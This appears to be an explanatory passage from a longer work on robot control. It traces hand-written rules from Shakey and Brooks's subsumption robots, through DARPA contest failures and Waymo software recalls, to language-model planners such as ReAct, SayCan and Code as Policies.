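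One remedy was to write down much more knowledge. The Cyc project tried this for common sense in general. From the 1980s onwards, teams of people entered facts and rules by hand. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* reports that Cyc has often been harshly criticized for its huge cost and unimpressive results. It adds that a system also needs a mechanism for applying such knowledge to real problems.

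### A correct rule about the wrong object

Every rule so far works only if the robot can detect whether the rule's condition holds. A rule that begins "if there is a cup on the table" needs a recogniser, a routine that uses camera data to detect whether a cup is there. Connecting a word in a rule to something in the world is called *grounding*. If the recogniser mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup, the robot will pour tea into the sugar even though the rule is correct.

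Shakey's builders tried to make recognition easy by using plain boxes in uniform colours, regular overhead lighting that kept shadows to a minimum, and floor tiles with no detectable markings. Before the robot rolled forward in an unfamiliar room, a vision routine checked the part of the image that showed its path for changes in brightness, which might mean an obstacle. In an account that Nilsson reprints, the builders describe their surprise that the routine detected the texture of the tiles and raised false alarms when the camera pointed steeply down. They could fix that by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections still caused false alarms. The rule "if something blocks the path, don't go forward" was right every time, but the routine couldn't reliably tell whether something blocked the path.

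Recognition errors add up within a single rule. If a rule has five conditions and the robot judges each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Adding conditions to make a rule safer therefore also gives the robot more chances to misjudge one.

Brooks, whose own robots had no central symbolic model, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that symbols will not match a robot's sensors and motors unless the designer grounds them carefully. He also doubted that one description of a scene could serve every purpose. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey has to climb on a box to reach some bananas, and the usual description covers boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. A programmer who chooses the vocabulary for a robot's rules therefore also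 decides which differences the robot can respond to.

### What learning changes

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes its rules one by one. This helps much more with some of these difficulties than with others.

| Difficulty | Mainly a problem of | In a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Too many situations | Labour, with a limit set by logic | Moves to collecting examples |
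| Stating what stays the same | Logic | Disappears |
| Deciding what is relevant | Logic and labour | Remains |
| Endless preconditions and side effects | Labour and logic | Shrinks, but remains |
| Grounding | Perception | Moves to training the recogniser |

Collecting examples can take a lot of labour. RT-2 relied on more than 130,000 recorded tasks. If each recording covered exactly one combination of yes-or-no features, they would cover every combination of only about 17 features, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. This comparison is rough because a recording contains many moments, but the model clearly has to generalise to situations that nobody recorded. It can do so because of the structure Chapman describes. Most differences between kitchens, for example, don't affect how to grasp a carton, though nothing guarantees that the model has learned the differences that do.

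A neural network doesn't need frame axioms because it doesn't derive the next situation by formal proof. A new photograph shows that the toaster hasn't moved, but it doesn't show the jars behind a closed door, so an agent still has to keep some old facts and decide which of them matter now. For a language model, part of that decision is what to keep in the context window. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers believe the frame problem also arises in neural networks, although much of its importance came from the older assumption that thinking consists of drawing inferences from sentence-like statements.

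Training on a vast amount of text gives a language model many of the common-sense defaults that Cyc's staff had to type in, such as that a spoon in a cup moves when the cup does. But the model can't learn from that text that a particular refrigerator has a loose handle.

The grounding problem depends on how the robot is built. A vision-language-action model turns images directly into movements, so it needs no separate yes-or-no answer to "is this a cup?". It can still reach for the wrong object, and an engineer then has no named condition to inspect. A general-purpose model that calls skills by name still needs the older kind of link between names and objects. When it calls "pick up the cup", some part of the system has to identify the cup, and if it chooses the wrong object, the robot can still pour the tea into the sugar.

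## What happened when rule-driven robots left controlled settings?

Shakey's builders wrote the robot's rules and also prepared the rooms it worked in. Brooks argued in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) that Shakey depended on this preparation. Dark rubber baseboards marked where each wall met the paler floor, so Shakey could find corners in its camera image and use them to correct its position. The rooms held so few blocks that one rarely hid another. Twenty years later, according to Brooks, nobody had shown a mobile robot that could match all of Shakey's abilities in an ordinary office. Robots that worked in Shakey's way were also slow, often taking one to five minutes for a single cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting.

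### Layers without a plan

Brooks developed an alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, at MIT in the mid-1980s. It connects sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, with no planner and no central model of the world. Each layer works without the ones above it, and a higher layer can override a lower one's output. Programmers still wrote the rules for each behaviour by hand, as a small state machine.

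His first robot of this kind, Allen, sensed its surroundings with sonar. Brooks describes three layers:

1. *Avoid.* Every sonar echo counts as a push away from the object, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The robot adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction if the total is large enough. A separate reflex stops it when something is right in front.
2. *Wander.* About every ten seconds, the robot picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes.
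3. *Explore.* The robot looks for a distant place and heads towards it, which replaces the random direction. It tracks its progress from the turning of its wheels, because the avoid layer may have pushed it off course.

If a person stands 1 m to Allen's left and a wall is 2 m to its right, the pushes are 1/1² = 1 to the right and 1/2² = 0.25 to the left. The robot moves right until the pushes nearly cancel, about 1.5 m from both the person and the wall. If the person steps closer, it moves again. Allen does this without a specific rule for being caught between a person and a wall.

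The same sum can trap a robot. If the pull towards a distant place has a strength of 1 and someone stands directly in the way, the push equals the pull 1 m from that person. A robot that relied on this sum alone would stop there, even with open floor on both sides.

Herbert, a later robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send each other messages. One drove the base until the arm faced a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started searching when the wheels stopped. The fingers closed when anything broke an infrared beam between them. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can and the arm would carry on as though it had found the can itself, but the fingers would also close on a pen.

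These robots coped with clutter and moving people, which Shakey's rooms didn't have, but their tasks were much simpler than rearranging boxes to reach a goal. Brooks acknowledged this, and listed as unsolved how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to combine information from several sensors when a task needs it. By 1991 several groups were adding a conventional planner on top of a set of fast reactions.

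### Two cars at an intersection

On 3 November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge on the streets of a former air base in California. Eleven driverless cars had to obey the state's traffic code over about 60 miles while sharing the roads with one another and with human-driven cars. The organisers kept some control by giving every team a digital map of the lanes a day ahead and having a driver follow each robot in a chase car, ready to pause it by radio.

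The robots mostly drove predictably and safely, but *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions or close calls between robots in six hours. Members of the MIT and Cornell teams wrote it together from both cars' logs, so they could trace their collision to fractions of a second.

Cornell's car, Skynet, was turning onto the main circuit. Its software had drawn the lane by joining the map's GPS points with straight lines, which cut off part of the road on this sharp bend. Concrete barriers filled much of the rest. A perception error then put a phantom obstacle in the lane for about two seconds, and Skynet's software treated the road as blocked. The car reversed and tried again. Its software first ignored small obstacles, then lane boundaries too, but still couldn't find a path, and the car stopped in the intersection.

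MIT's car, Talos, approached from behind. A software bug had made its model of the lane 3 m too wide, so it drove past Skynet's chase car instead of queuing, and then began to pass Skynet on the left. A slight change in Skynet's sensor readings then made its path look clear, and it moved forward. Skynet's planner did not account for Talos, which was outside its narrower model of the lane. Talos turned right in front of Skynet to enter the main circuit. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before the impact, which at about 2 m/s left roughly a metre. Both cars had minor scrapes and finished the race.

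Several written rules contributed, and each had been sensible somewhere else:

| Rule | What it was for | What happened here |
|---|---|---|
| Talos: treat an object as moving only above 3 m/s | Stationary objects that seem to move as the car's viewpoint changes | Skynet was moving at 1.5 m/s, so Talos made no prediction of its path |
| Talos: keep no standing distance from objects inside an intersection | Signposts, traffic islands and trees | The object was a car |
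| Talos: get inside the new lane quickly | Oncoming traffic, as in a qualifying test | The road was one-way, and the turn led into Skynet |
| Skynet: don't reverse a second time | Avoiding an endless loop | Skynet waited in the intersection |

The 3 m/s rule resulted from earlier fixes. MIT's team had first treated anything the size of a car as a car, which caused many false alarms on cluttered streets. Then, during a test drive, sensor noise made the software lose track of a waiting car and give it a new number when it detected the car again. Talos treated it as a new arrival and went ahead of it. The team therefore stopped labelling objects as vehicles and classified them as moving or static. This worked well for most of the race, but the software had no category for a car that had stopped and was about to start.

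Human drivers expect a stopped car to start moving. Earlier that day, Skynet had paused in the wrong lane, and the driver of another robot's chase car drove onto the kerb rather than pass in front of it.

However, better rules would not have been enough. The phantom obstacle came from perception, and the extra lane width was an ordinary bug. When the researchers later ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the frames and detected vehicles that weren't there. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that, apart from the lane bug, the causes reflected hard trade-offs in perception and planning.

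### Falls and operator errors

DARPA's next test of robots outside the laboratory imitated a disaster site. At the Robotics Challenge finals in 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle and get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, move a plug between sockets, cross rubble and climb stairs. They had an hour, and for much of that time the organisers degraded the radio link to the human operators. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* records that 19 of the 23 teams scored points. Only three completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

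For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain what had gone wrong. All of the top six teams reported a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Operators typically pointed out an object in the camera image, and the software then worked out the steps and kept the robot balanced. Atkeson and colleagues had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but came to believe that the operators were. They found no evidence that fast movement had caused a fall, although videos of the falls, which drew more than a million views, could easily give the impression that the robots had moved too fast or lost their balance on difficult ground.

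Other failures did come from fixed assumptions. Most teams had a single plan for each task that specified the size and position of the objects. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP crashed the car after it lost contact with its operators while driving, at a time when a full connection was scheduled. Atkeson and colleagues thought it could easily have stopped by itself. Their own robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes during a similar loss of contact, because they hadn't programmed anything for it to do.

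Three teams also had bugs that they had missed despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation or formal proofs would have helped much, because a proof depends on assumptions about factors such as friction, heat and worn parts, and a real robot may violate those assumptions.

One simple hand-written rule worked well. The joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon used software that continually estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when the estimates suggested it was about to push itself over, whatever the cause. Stopping gave the operator time to step in, which prevented several falls in practice and in the contest. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, the team credits such checks with getting it through the contest without people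 on the course having to rescue the robot.

Teams reported voluntarily, and the researchers who compiled the reports were also competitors. Their account is therefore more reliable about what kinds of things went wrong than about how often each happened.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

A contest lasts only a day or two, so the robots in it encounter few rare situations. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has cars on public roads all the time. Its software combines learned parts with parts that engineers wrote, so a mistake by one of its cars isn't necessarily a failure of written rules.

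*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 cases in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a bad choice between two aims, and the second an error of perception. Waymo didn't say whether the learned or the hand-written part of the software was responsible for either.

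By the end of June, Waymo had installed new software in all its driverless cars. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures, which makes the road a little more like a controlled setting.

But three more cars then drove into a closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, another car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department noted that the incidents had continued despite Waymo's earlier corrections, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere and filed two more recalls,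 one for closed lanes and one for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company had received no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a fix.

Overall, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own published analyses.

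Both records can be accurate. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count. Closed lanes are also a tiny share of all driving, so a system can have an excellent average even if it handles them badly and endangers road workers who rely on cones to keep cars out.

Waymo's record can't show whether learned control handles surprises better than written rules. A fair test would run both on the same robot with the same sensors, then change the surroundings in ways that neither group of developers had prepared for. DARPA gave its teams the same tasks, but their robots, operators and software all differed. Brooks complained in 1991 that roboticists mostly built demonstrations, with no control experiment to compare them against.

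### Changing one rule without breaking another

An earlier Waymo recall has a clearer cause. Engineers had designed the software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes began to calculate that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It changed the software to prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way.

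Large sets of rules often break like this, because a change in one place alters what happens in another. A *behaviour tree* arranges written rules so that such changes are easier to manage. Game programmers popularised it in the 2000s for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists then adopted it. Its branches end in checks and skills, which report success, failure or "still running" to the branch above. A *sequence* runs its parts in order until one fails, while a *fallback* tries them in order until one succeeds. The program goes through the tree from the top many times a second.

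For the milk robot, the tree could be this sequence:

1. Is the carton on the shelf? If not:
   - Is the refrigerator door open? If not, open it.
   - Is the carton in the gripper? If not, fetch it.
   - Is the robot at the refrigerator? If not, drive there.
   - Set the carton down on the shelf.
2. Is the refrigerator door shut? If not, push it shut.

Each "if not" is a fallback. In the state machine for this task, a robot that dropped the carton on the way to the refrigerator went on to close the door with an empty gripper. With the tree, the robot detects the empty gripper on the next pass and fetches the carton, without anyone having written a rule for dropping it during the drive. Shakey's PLANEX kept track of its place in a plan in much the same way, by rechecking conditions before each action.

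Behaviour trees are also easier to maintain. A state machine with 20 stages has up to 20 × 19 = 380 possible jumps between stages, and a 21st stage adds up to 40 more for the programmer to consider. In a behaviour tree, a programmer can add "push the jars aside" just before "set the carton down", and the branches above it use only its result, which is success, failure or "still running".

The tree can't supply knowledge that the programmer left out. Closing the refrigerator door hides the shelf, so if the first check uses only the latest photograph, it fails, and the robot opens the door again to put away a carton that is already there. To avoid this, the robot has to remember having seen the carton on the shelf. The programmer also still decides the order of the branches. A tree that put "don't block the bus" ahead of "stay stopped for flashing lights" could cause the same mistake that Waymo's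 cars made, although an engineer reading the tree might spot the problem sooner.

### Where written rules still work

Written rules are enough in some settings, such as the drilling arm's factory cell. Brooks's example is an industrial spray-painter, which makes a fixed series of movements without detecting the shape of the object in front of it.

Written rules can also run on very little hardware. Two of Brooks's robots, the toy cars Tom and Jerry, avoided obstacles, wandered and followed moving objects. Their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

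In a simple enough setting, engineers can test every case. A machine whose response depends only on the current readings of ten on-off sensors can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. At ten seconds each, a technician could test them all in under three hours. With the kitchen's 30 features, the same test would take about 340 years. When something goes wrong, an engineer can find the rule responsible, as the MIT and Cornell teams did from their logs.

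The cost of written rules depends largely on how often the setting changes. Suppose an engineer needs 16 hours to reprogram a drilling arm for a new part. That comes to about 0.6 seconds of the engineer's time per part over 100,000 identical parts, but about 19 minutes per part over a batch of 50, where a person with a hand drill may well be cheaper.

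## How does a language model choose the next step?

Much of the work of reprogramming a robot is turning each new task into stages, checks and responses. If a language model does the planning, the owner of the milk robot can ask it to put away the eggs instead by changing only one word of the request. The grasping skill may need work, because eggs break more easily than a carton, but nobody has to write a new sequence of steps.

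### One pass through the loop

Suppose the milk robot has opened the refrigerator, and its latest photograph shows a shelf full of jars. A general-purpose model does the planning. The harness, the software around the model, offers it a handful of skills, such as going to a place, picking up an object and pushing objects aside. The model can also ask the owner a question. One pass through the loop might look like this:

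| Part of the cycle | Contents |
|---|---|
| In the context | General instructions, a description of each skill, the owner's request, every earlier photograph, call and result, and the new photograph of the shelf |
| What the model writes | A note that the shelf has no room for the carton, then a request for the skill "push aside" with the inputs "jars" and "middle shelf" |
| What the harness executes | A check that the skill exists and the request has the right form, then the skill itself, which finds the jars in the camera image and moves the arm |
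| What comes back | A line of text ("moved 2 jars, gripper empty") and a new photograph |

If the new photograph shows a gap on the shelf, the model will probably ask for the carton on the next pass.

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and this repeats until the request is complete. The chosen step is therefore a likely continuation of everything in the context. The model has no built-in procedure like that of STRIPS, Shakey's planner, which searched for operators whose effects matched the goal. Engineers who can't retrain the model can still change what the context holds and what form the answer may take, and most of the methods they have tried since 2022 do one or the other.

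### Writing down the reasoning

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, write reasoning between its actions. At step t, the context is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the observations and actions so far. An ordinary action changes the surroundings and produces a new observation. A piece of reasoning, called a *thought*, is only added to the context, which becomes (cₜ, thought) and so affects the tokens that follow. Once the milk robot's record contains "the shelf is full, so make room before fetching the carton", pushing the jars aside becomes a more likely next step.

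They got the model to do this by *prompting* it, which means putting instructions or examples in the text it receives, rather than by training it. Their examples were a few similar tasks that a person had solved while writing down the reasoning.

One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent types commands such as "go to coffeetable 1", reads what happens, and has to complete chores such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. Yao and colleagues ran 134 games that were not in the training set, with six versions of the prompt. The best version completed 71% of the games, and the average was 57%. Without thoughts in the examples, the best version completed 45%. In one game, the agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each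 type of task, completed 37%.

Both versions saw the result of every action, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of feedback, and it may not measure the value of reasoning either. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the prompt's examples resembled the test games, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results.

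A different test, with questions that needed facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, gives better evidence about the effect of looking things up. The model got 29.4% right by reasoning alone and 27.4% when it could also search Wikipedia, but it made different mistakes. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from each version. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none with it. Reasoning errors caused 16% of the failures without search and 47% with it. With search, the model frequently repeated the same thought and action, much as Shakey would have repeated a failed push without its safeguard. Another 23% of the failures with search came from searches that returned nothing useful.

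Developers now train models to reason before they act, so engineers have less need for such examples. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. The guide also tells programmers to send the model's reasoning back to the model along with the results of its actions, which keeps ReAct's alternation of reasoning, action and observation.

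### Scoring the skills a robot has

A model that writes freely can propose something the robot can't do. If asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system tested on a one-armed robot. SayCan prevented this problem by making the model choose from a list.

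For each skill on the list, SayCan calculates how probable its description is as the next line of the plan by multiplying the probabilities of the description's tokens. If "open" has a probability of 0.4, "the" has 0.95 after "open", and "refrigerator" has 0.8 after "open the", then "open the refrigerator" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.3.

That number reflects how well the skill suits the request, but not whether the robot can carry it out from where it stands. A second neural network estimates this from the camera image. It learned from attempts that earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average reward it predicts is roughly the probability of success. SayCan then picks the skill with the highest product:

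score = p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | skill, current state).

Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails makes no progress and one that succeeds makes progress with the probability that the language model gave it.

Suppose the milk robot is standing at the closed refrigerator, and the carton is on the counter across the room.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
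|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the carton | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Open the refrigerator | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would reach for a carton that is several metres away. SayCan opens the refrigerator.

The same formula can favour an easy skill over the right one. If the refrigerator door is stiff, opening it might score 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Driving to the table might score 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the robot would drive to the table, even though that doesn't help it get the milk.

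Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five locations. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been developed, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, SayCan planned almost as well, at 81%, but the skills worked less often and the robot completed only 60%. When the engineers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

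Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest for requests that began with the task partly done, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 7 of those 11 requests correctly with the estimates and 2 without them. These results are from 2022. Today's language models are far stronger than PaLM, but a stronger planner would not have made the drawer skills work.

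SayCan only partly closed the loop. It used the current scene to choose each skill, but added that skill to the list of steps whether or not it had worked. If the robot dropped the carton, the text would still show "pick up the carton" as a completed step. SayCan might still avoid choosing to set the carton down next, because that skill has a low chance of success with an empty gripper, but the text would not show why it was likely to fail. A follow-up called Inner Monologue added the result of each skill to the text.

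### Letting the model write the program

A list of skills limits what the owner can ask for. SayCan would need a specific skill for moving a can a bit to the right. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the model wrote a short Python program instead. Programmers supplied basic functions, such as finding an object's position or placing one object on another, and a few examples of commands with matching code. The model combined the functions to carry out new commands.

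One command was to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl. The model wrote a loop that compared the two positions before each move. None of the examples in its prompt contained such a loop.

The finished program is its own closed loop and runs without calling the model again, so it can take new readings much more often than a model that needs several seconds to answer. But it reacts only to the conditions it checks. If the model writes "while the door is shut, pull the handle", the robot will pull forever on a door with a child lock, as the state machine did. This is the same kind of rule that programmers write by hand, but it has to cover only one request in one kitchen, and the model can write another when the situation changes.

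Liang and colleagues compared this method with CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls. On familiar multi-step tasks, CLIPort succeeded 78.8% of the time and the written programs 97.2%. On unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar objects or places, CLIPort fell to zero and the programs to 80%, while a language model that planned in words instead of code reached 64%. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required exact positions, succeeding 97.3% of the time against 89.3% for the programs. The programs' main advantage was therefore on new tasks.

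The method cannot check in advance whether a program is correct, and it assumes that every request is feasible. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code, still describes the link to the physical world as the central bottleneck. Code works with discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on its calibration and on what it touches. Some later systems give the code more structure. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes one, Code-BT, that converts a model's programs into behaviour trees.

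### How current models call tools

In most current agents, the model acts through *tool calls*. A tool is any operation the harness offers the model, such as a web search or a robot's skill. The model only writes a structured request, and other software carries it out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

Programmers using OpenAI's models define each tool by its name, a description of when to use it, and a list of the inputs it accepts. For "push aside", the inputs might be the name of an object and a shelf, which must be "top", "middle" or "bottom". A strict setting makes the model's requests follow this definition, so the milk robot's model couldn't give "the shelf with the cheese" as the shelf, though it could still give the wrong shelf.

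The definition matters because it is all the model knows about a tool before using it. Anthropic notes that its model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. If the description of "pick up" doesn't mention that the arm can lift only 1 kg, the model can't account for that limit until the arm fails to lift a heavy bottle. OpenAI suggests asking whether a human intern could use the tool correctly given only the same information.

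Tool descriptions also take up space in the context. OpenAI recommends offering fewer than 20 tools at the start and letting the model search for others when it needs them. Anthropic says its models use certain tools more reliably because they were trained with those exact definitions. Those tools are for jobs such as editing files and controlling a browser, so a robot's skills don't get this benefit.

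A tool can control a single movement instead of a whole skill. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that earlier language models gave robots high-level instructions, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions that a gripper should move to. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model's main tool took a target position, an angle and a gripper opening. Astra scored 38.0 out of 100 with this tool, and 34.6 with named skills such as "pick" and "handover" in its place.

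Code seemed to help, but in a different role from the one it had in *Code as Policies*. In 42 of the episodes, Astra ran code 132 times, and 93% of those runs were for geometry, mostly working out where something was in space from its position in the camera images. In a task with test tubes, it calculated the line through a tube's centre, and its next command sent the gripper to within 1.2 mm of that line. The overall score rose from 42.4 to 50.3, but Wang and colleagues also removed a limit on the number of decisions, so code may not account for the whole increase.

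### Looking up what the model hasn't learned

A language model's training can't have covered a particular kitchen or a particular robot's software. The harness can supply this information through *retrieval*, which means finding relevant stored material and placing it in the context. The usual method has four steps:

1. Divide the stored material into short pieces.
2. Use a neural network to turn each piece into a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
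3. Turn the request into a vector in the same way.
4. Compare the request with every piece, and put the few closest ones in the context.

A common measure of closeness between two vectors q and s is the cosine of the angle between them, q·s / (|q||s|). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose "put the milk away" has the vector (3, 4).

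| Stored piece | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Storing food in the refrigerator | (4, 3) | (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 |
| Pouring milk into a cup | (0, 5) | (0 + 20)/25 = 0.80 |
| Drawing on a plate | (4, −3) | (12 − 12)/25 = 0 |

If the harness retrieves two pieces, the model also receives instructions for pouring milk, which resemble the request but don't help with it.

Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, used retrieval in a robot called ELLMER. They told it that someone was tired, had friends coming for cake, and wanted a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. GPT-4 chose to make coffee. It retrieved code examples that the researchers had checked, for movements such as opening a drawer, scooping powder and pouring, and adapted them to the scene. The robot then made the coffee and drew on the plate.

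The retrieved code had feedback built in. When the robot put down a mug, for example, a force sensor detected the upward push of the table. While pouring, the robot used the change in weight to estimate how much water had left the kettle. The researchers also built limits of 5 cm per second and 20 newtons into the basic movements, so a mistake in the model's code could not override them. But the robot had trouble switching to another task midway, and the researchers suggest consulting the language model more often so that it can revise the plan.

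A separate test of retrieval used 80 requests that a language model had written to match the stored examples. It measured the plans' "faithfulness", meaning accuracy without invented content. GPT-4 scored 0.74 with the whole collection in its context and 0.88 with retrieval. This suggests that leaving out irrelevant material can help even when everything would fit. These scores are for written plans, though, so they don't show that the robot would succeed more often.

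Similarity can also mislead a robot that retrieves demonstrations by appearance. A gripper just above a carton looks much the same before it grasps the carton and after it lets go, but the correct next movement is different. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how far the robot has progressed through its task and retrieves a piece of a demonstration from the same stage. On eight unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, this raised the success rate of a vision-language-action model from 6.2% to 23.8%, compared with 15.0% for retrieval by appearance alone.

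### When recorded experience helps

Two studies of GPT-6 Astra in late 2026 reached different conclusions about giving a model demonstrations. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint research team let the model study recordings of successful attempts before each test and write a "knowledge package" for the task. The packages generally contained:

- written guidance on the goal and the order of the steps
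- sample movements and grasps
- reference images
- small programs for finding a recorded movement and turning it into commands
- checks for success, with remedies for common failures
- notes on the robot and on where the material came from

The team then froze the package, so the model could read it during the test but not add to it. The model typically read the guidance, used one of the programs to fetch a movement, adapted that movement to the scene and compared the result with the reference images. In one task, the model allowed for a difference of 4 to 5 cm in the height of the work surface. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, the packages raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

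Wang and colleagues tried three simpler forms of experience on RoboDojo and found no clear overall gain from any of them.

| What the model received | Score out of 100 | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| 16 images from one successful attempt at the task | 39.9 | $5.11 |
| A text record of the movements in that attempt | 35.2 | $5.84 |
| A library of skills that an AI agent wrote and revised over five rounds | 37.0 | $5.43 |

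The experience did change how the robot moved. In the 42 episodes that Wang and colleagues reviewed closely, all three forms cut collisions between the robot's arms from six to none, and the library reduced the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 47 to 33. But a task can fail in other ways. One task required the robot to use both arms to flip a tile and add it to a row. The model passed the tile from one arm to the other only when it had a demonstration, and it then knocked the row over on the final push and scored zero.

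The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. A knowledge package could draw on all the recordings available for a task and included programs that turned recorded movements into commands. Wang and colleagues gave the model one attempt per task and told it not to copy the coordinates. The SIMPLE tests also closely resembled the demonstrations, and the joint team found that the benefit weakened as tasks differed more from the recorded ones. Wang and colleagues do not rule out larger gains from more practice, since their library came from only one practice attempt at each task.

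Both studies ran these comparisons largely or entirely in simulation, where demonstrations are easy to produce. For a robot in a home, this evidence suggests that a few recordings of it using the owner's own refrigerator would probably help more than a large collection from other kitchens. But somebody would have to make those recordings, which would bring back some of the labour that the language model was supposed to save.

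### What the model fills in, and why that is no guarantee

The instruction "Put the milk away" doesn't say that the carton belongs in the refrigerator, that it should stand upright, or that the door should be shut afterwards. A programmer writing rules for a robot has to specify each of these defaults, but a language model can supply many of them from its training.

In an early example, SayCan, someone said they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack. The robot brought water and an apple, although nobody had written a rule connecting exercise with apples. Likewise, the request given to ELLMER never mentioned coffee.

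The model can also handle wording that no programmer listed. In the mock kitchen, SayCan planned successfully for all 15 requests that used everyday verbs such as "restock", and for 14 of 15 that spelled out the movements in more formal language. Its plans were almost as good when the requests were in Chinese, French or Spanish. In *Code as Policies*, the model took "sea-colored block" to mean the blue one. It could also turn vague words into numbers. In one example, it moved a block 10 cm when the command included "a bit", compared with 30 cm for a command without those words.

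These guesses are sensible but can be wrong for the person who asked. An owner who says "a bit" may mean 2 cm. Long-life milk can go in a cupboard, and someone who is baking may want the carton left on the counter. The model can avoid such mistakes only if the relevant fact is in its context or it stops to ask.

A language model can also miss a default that it would state correctly if asked. SayCan often stopped long tasks too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, and it struggled with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple". It handled the apple request better when it wrote out its reasoning first. Newer models are much better, but the joint team found that GPT-6 Astra could lose track of changes it had made outside its current step, such as leaving a refrigerator open. The state machine for the milk task avoids this mistake because its last stage closes the door.

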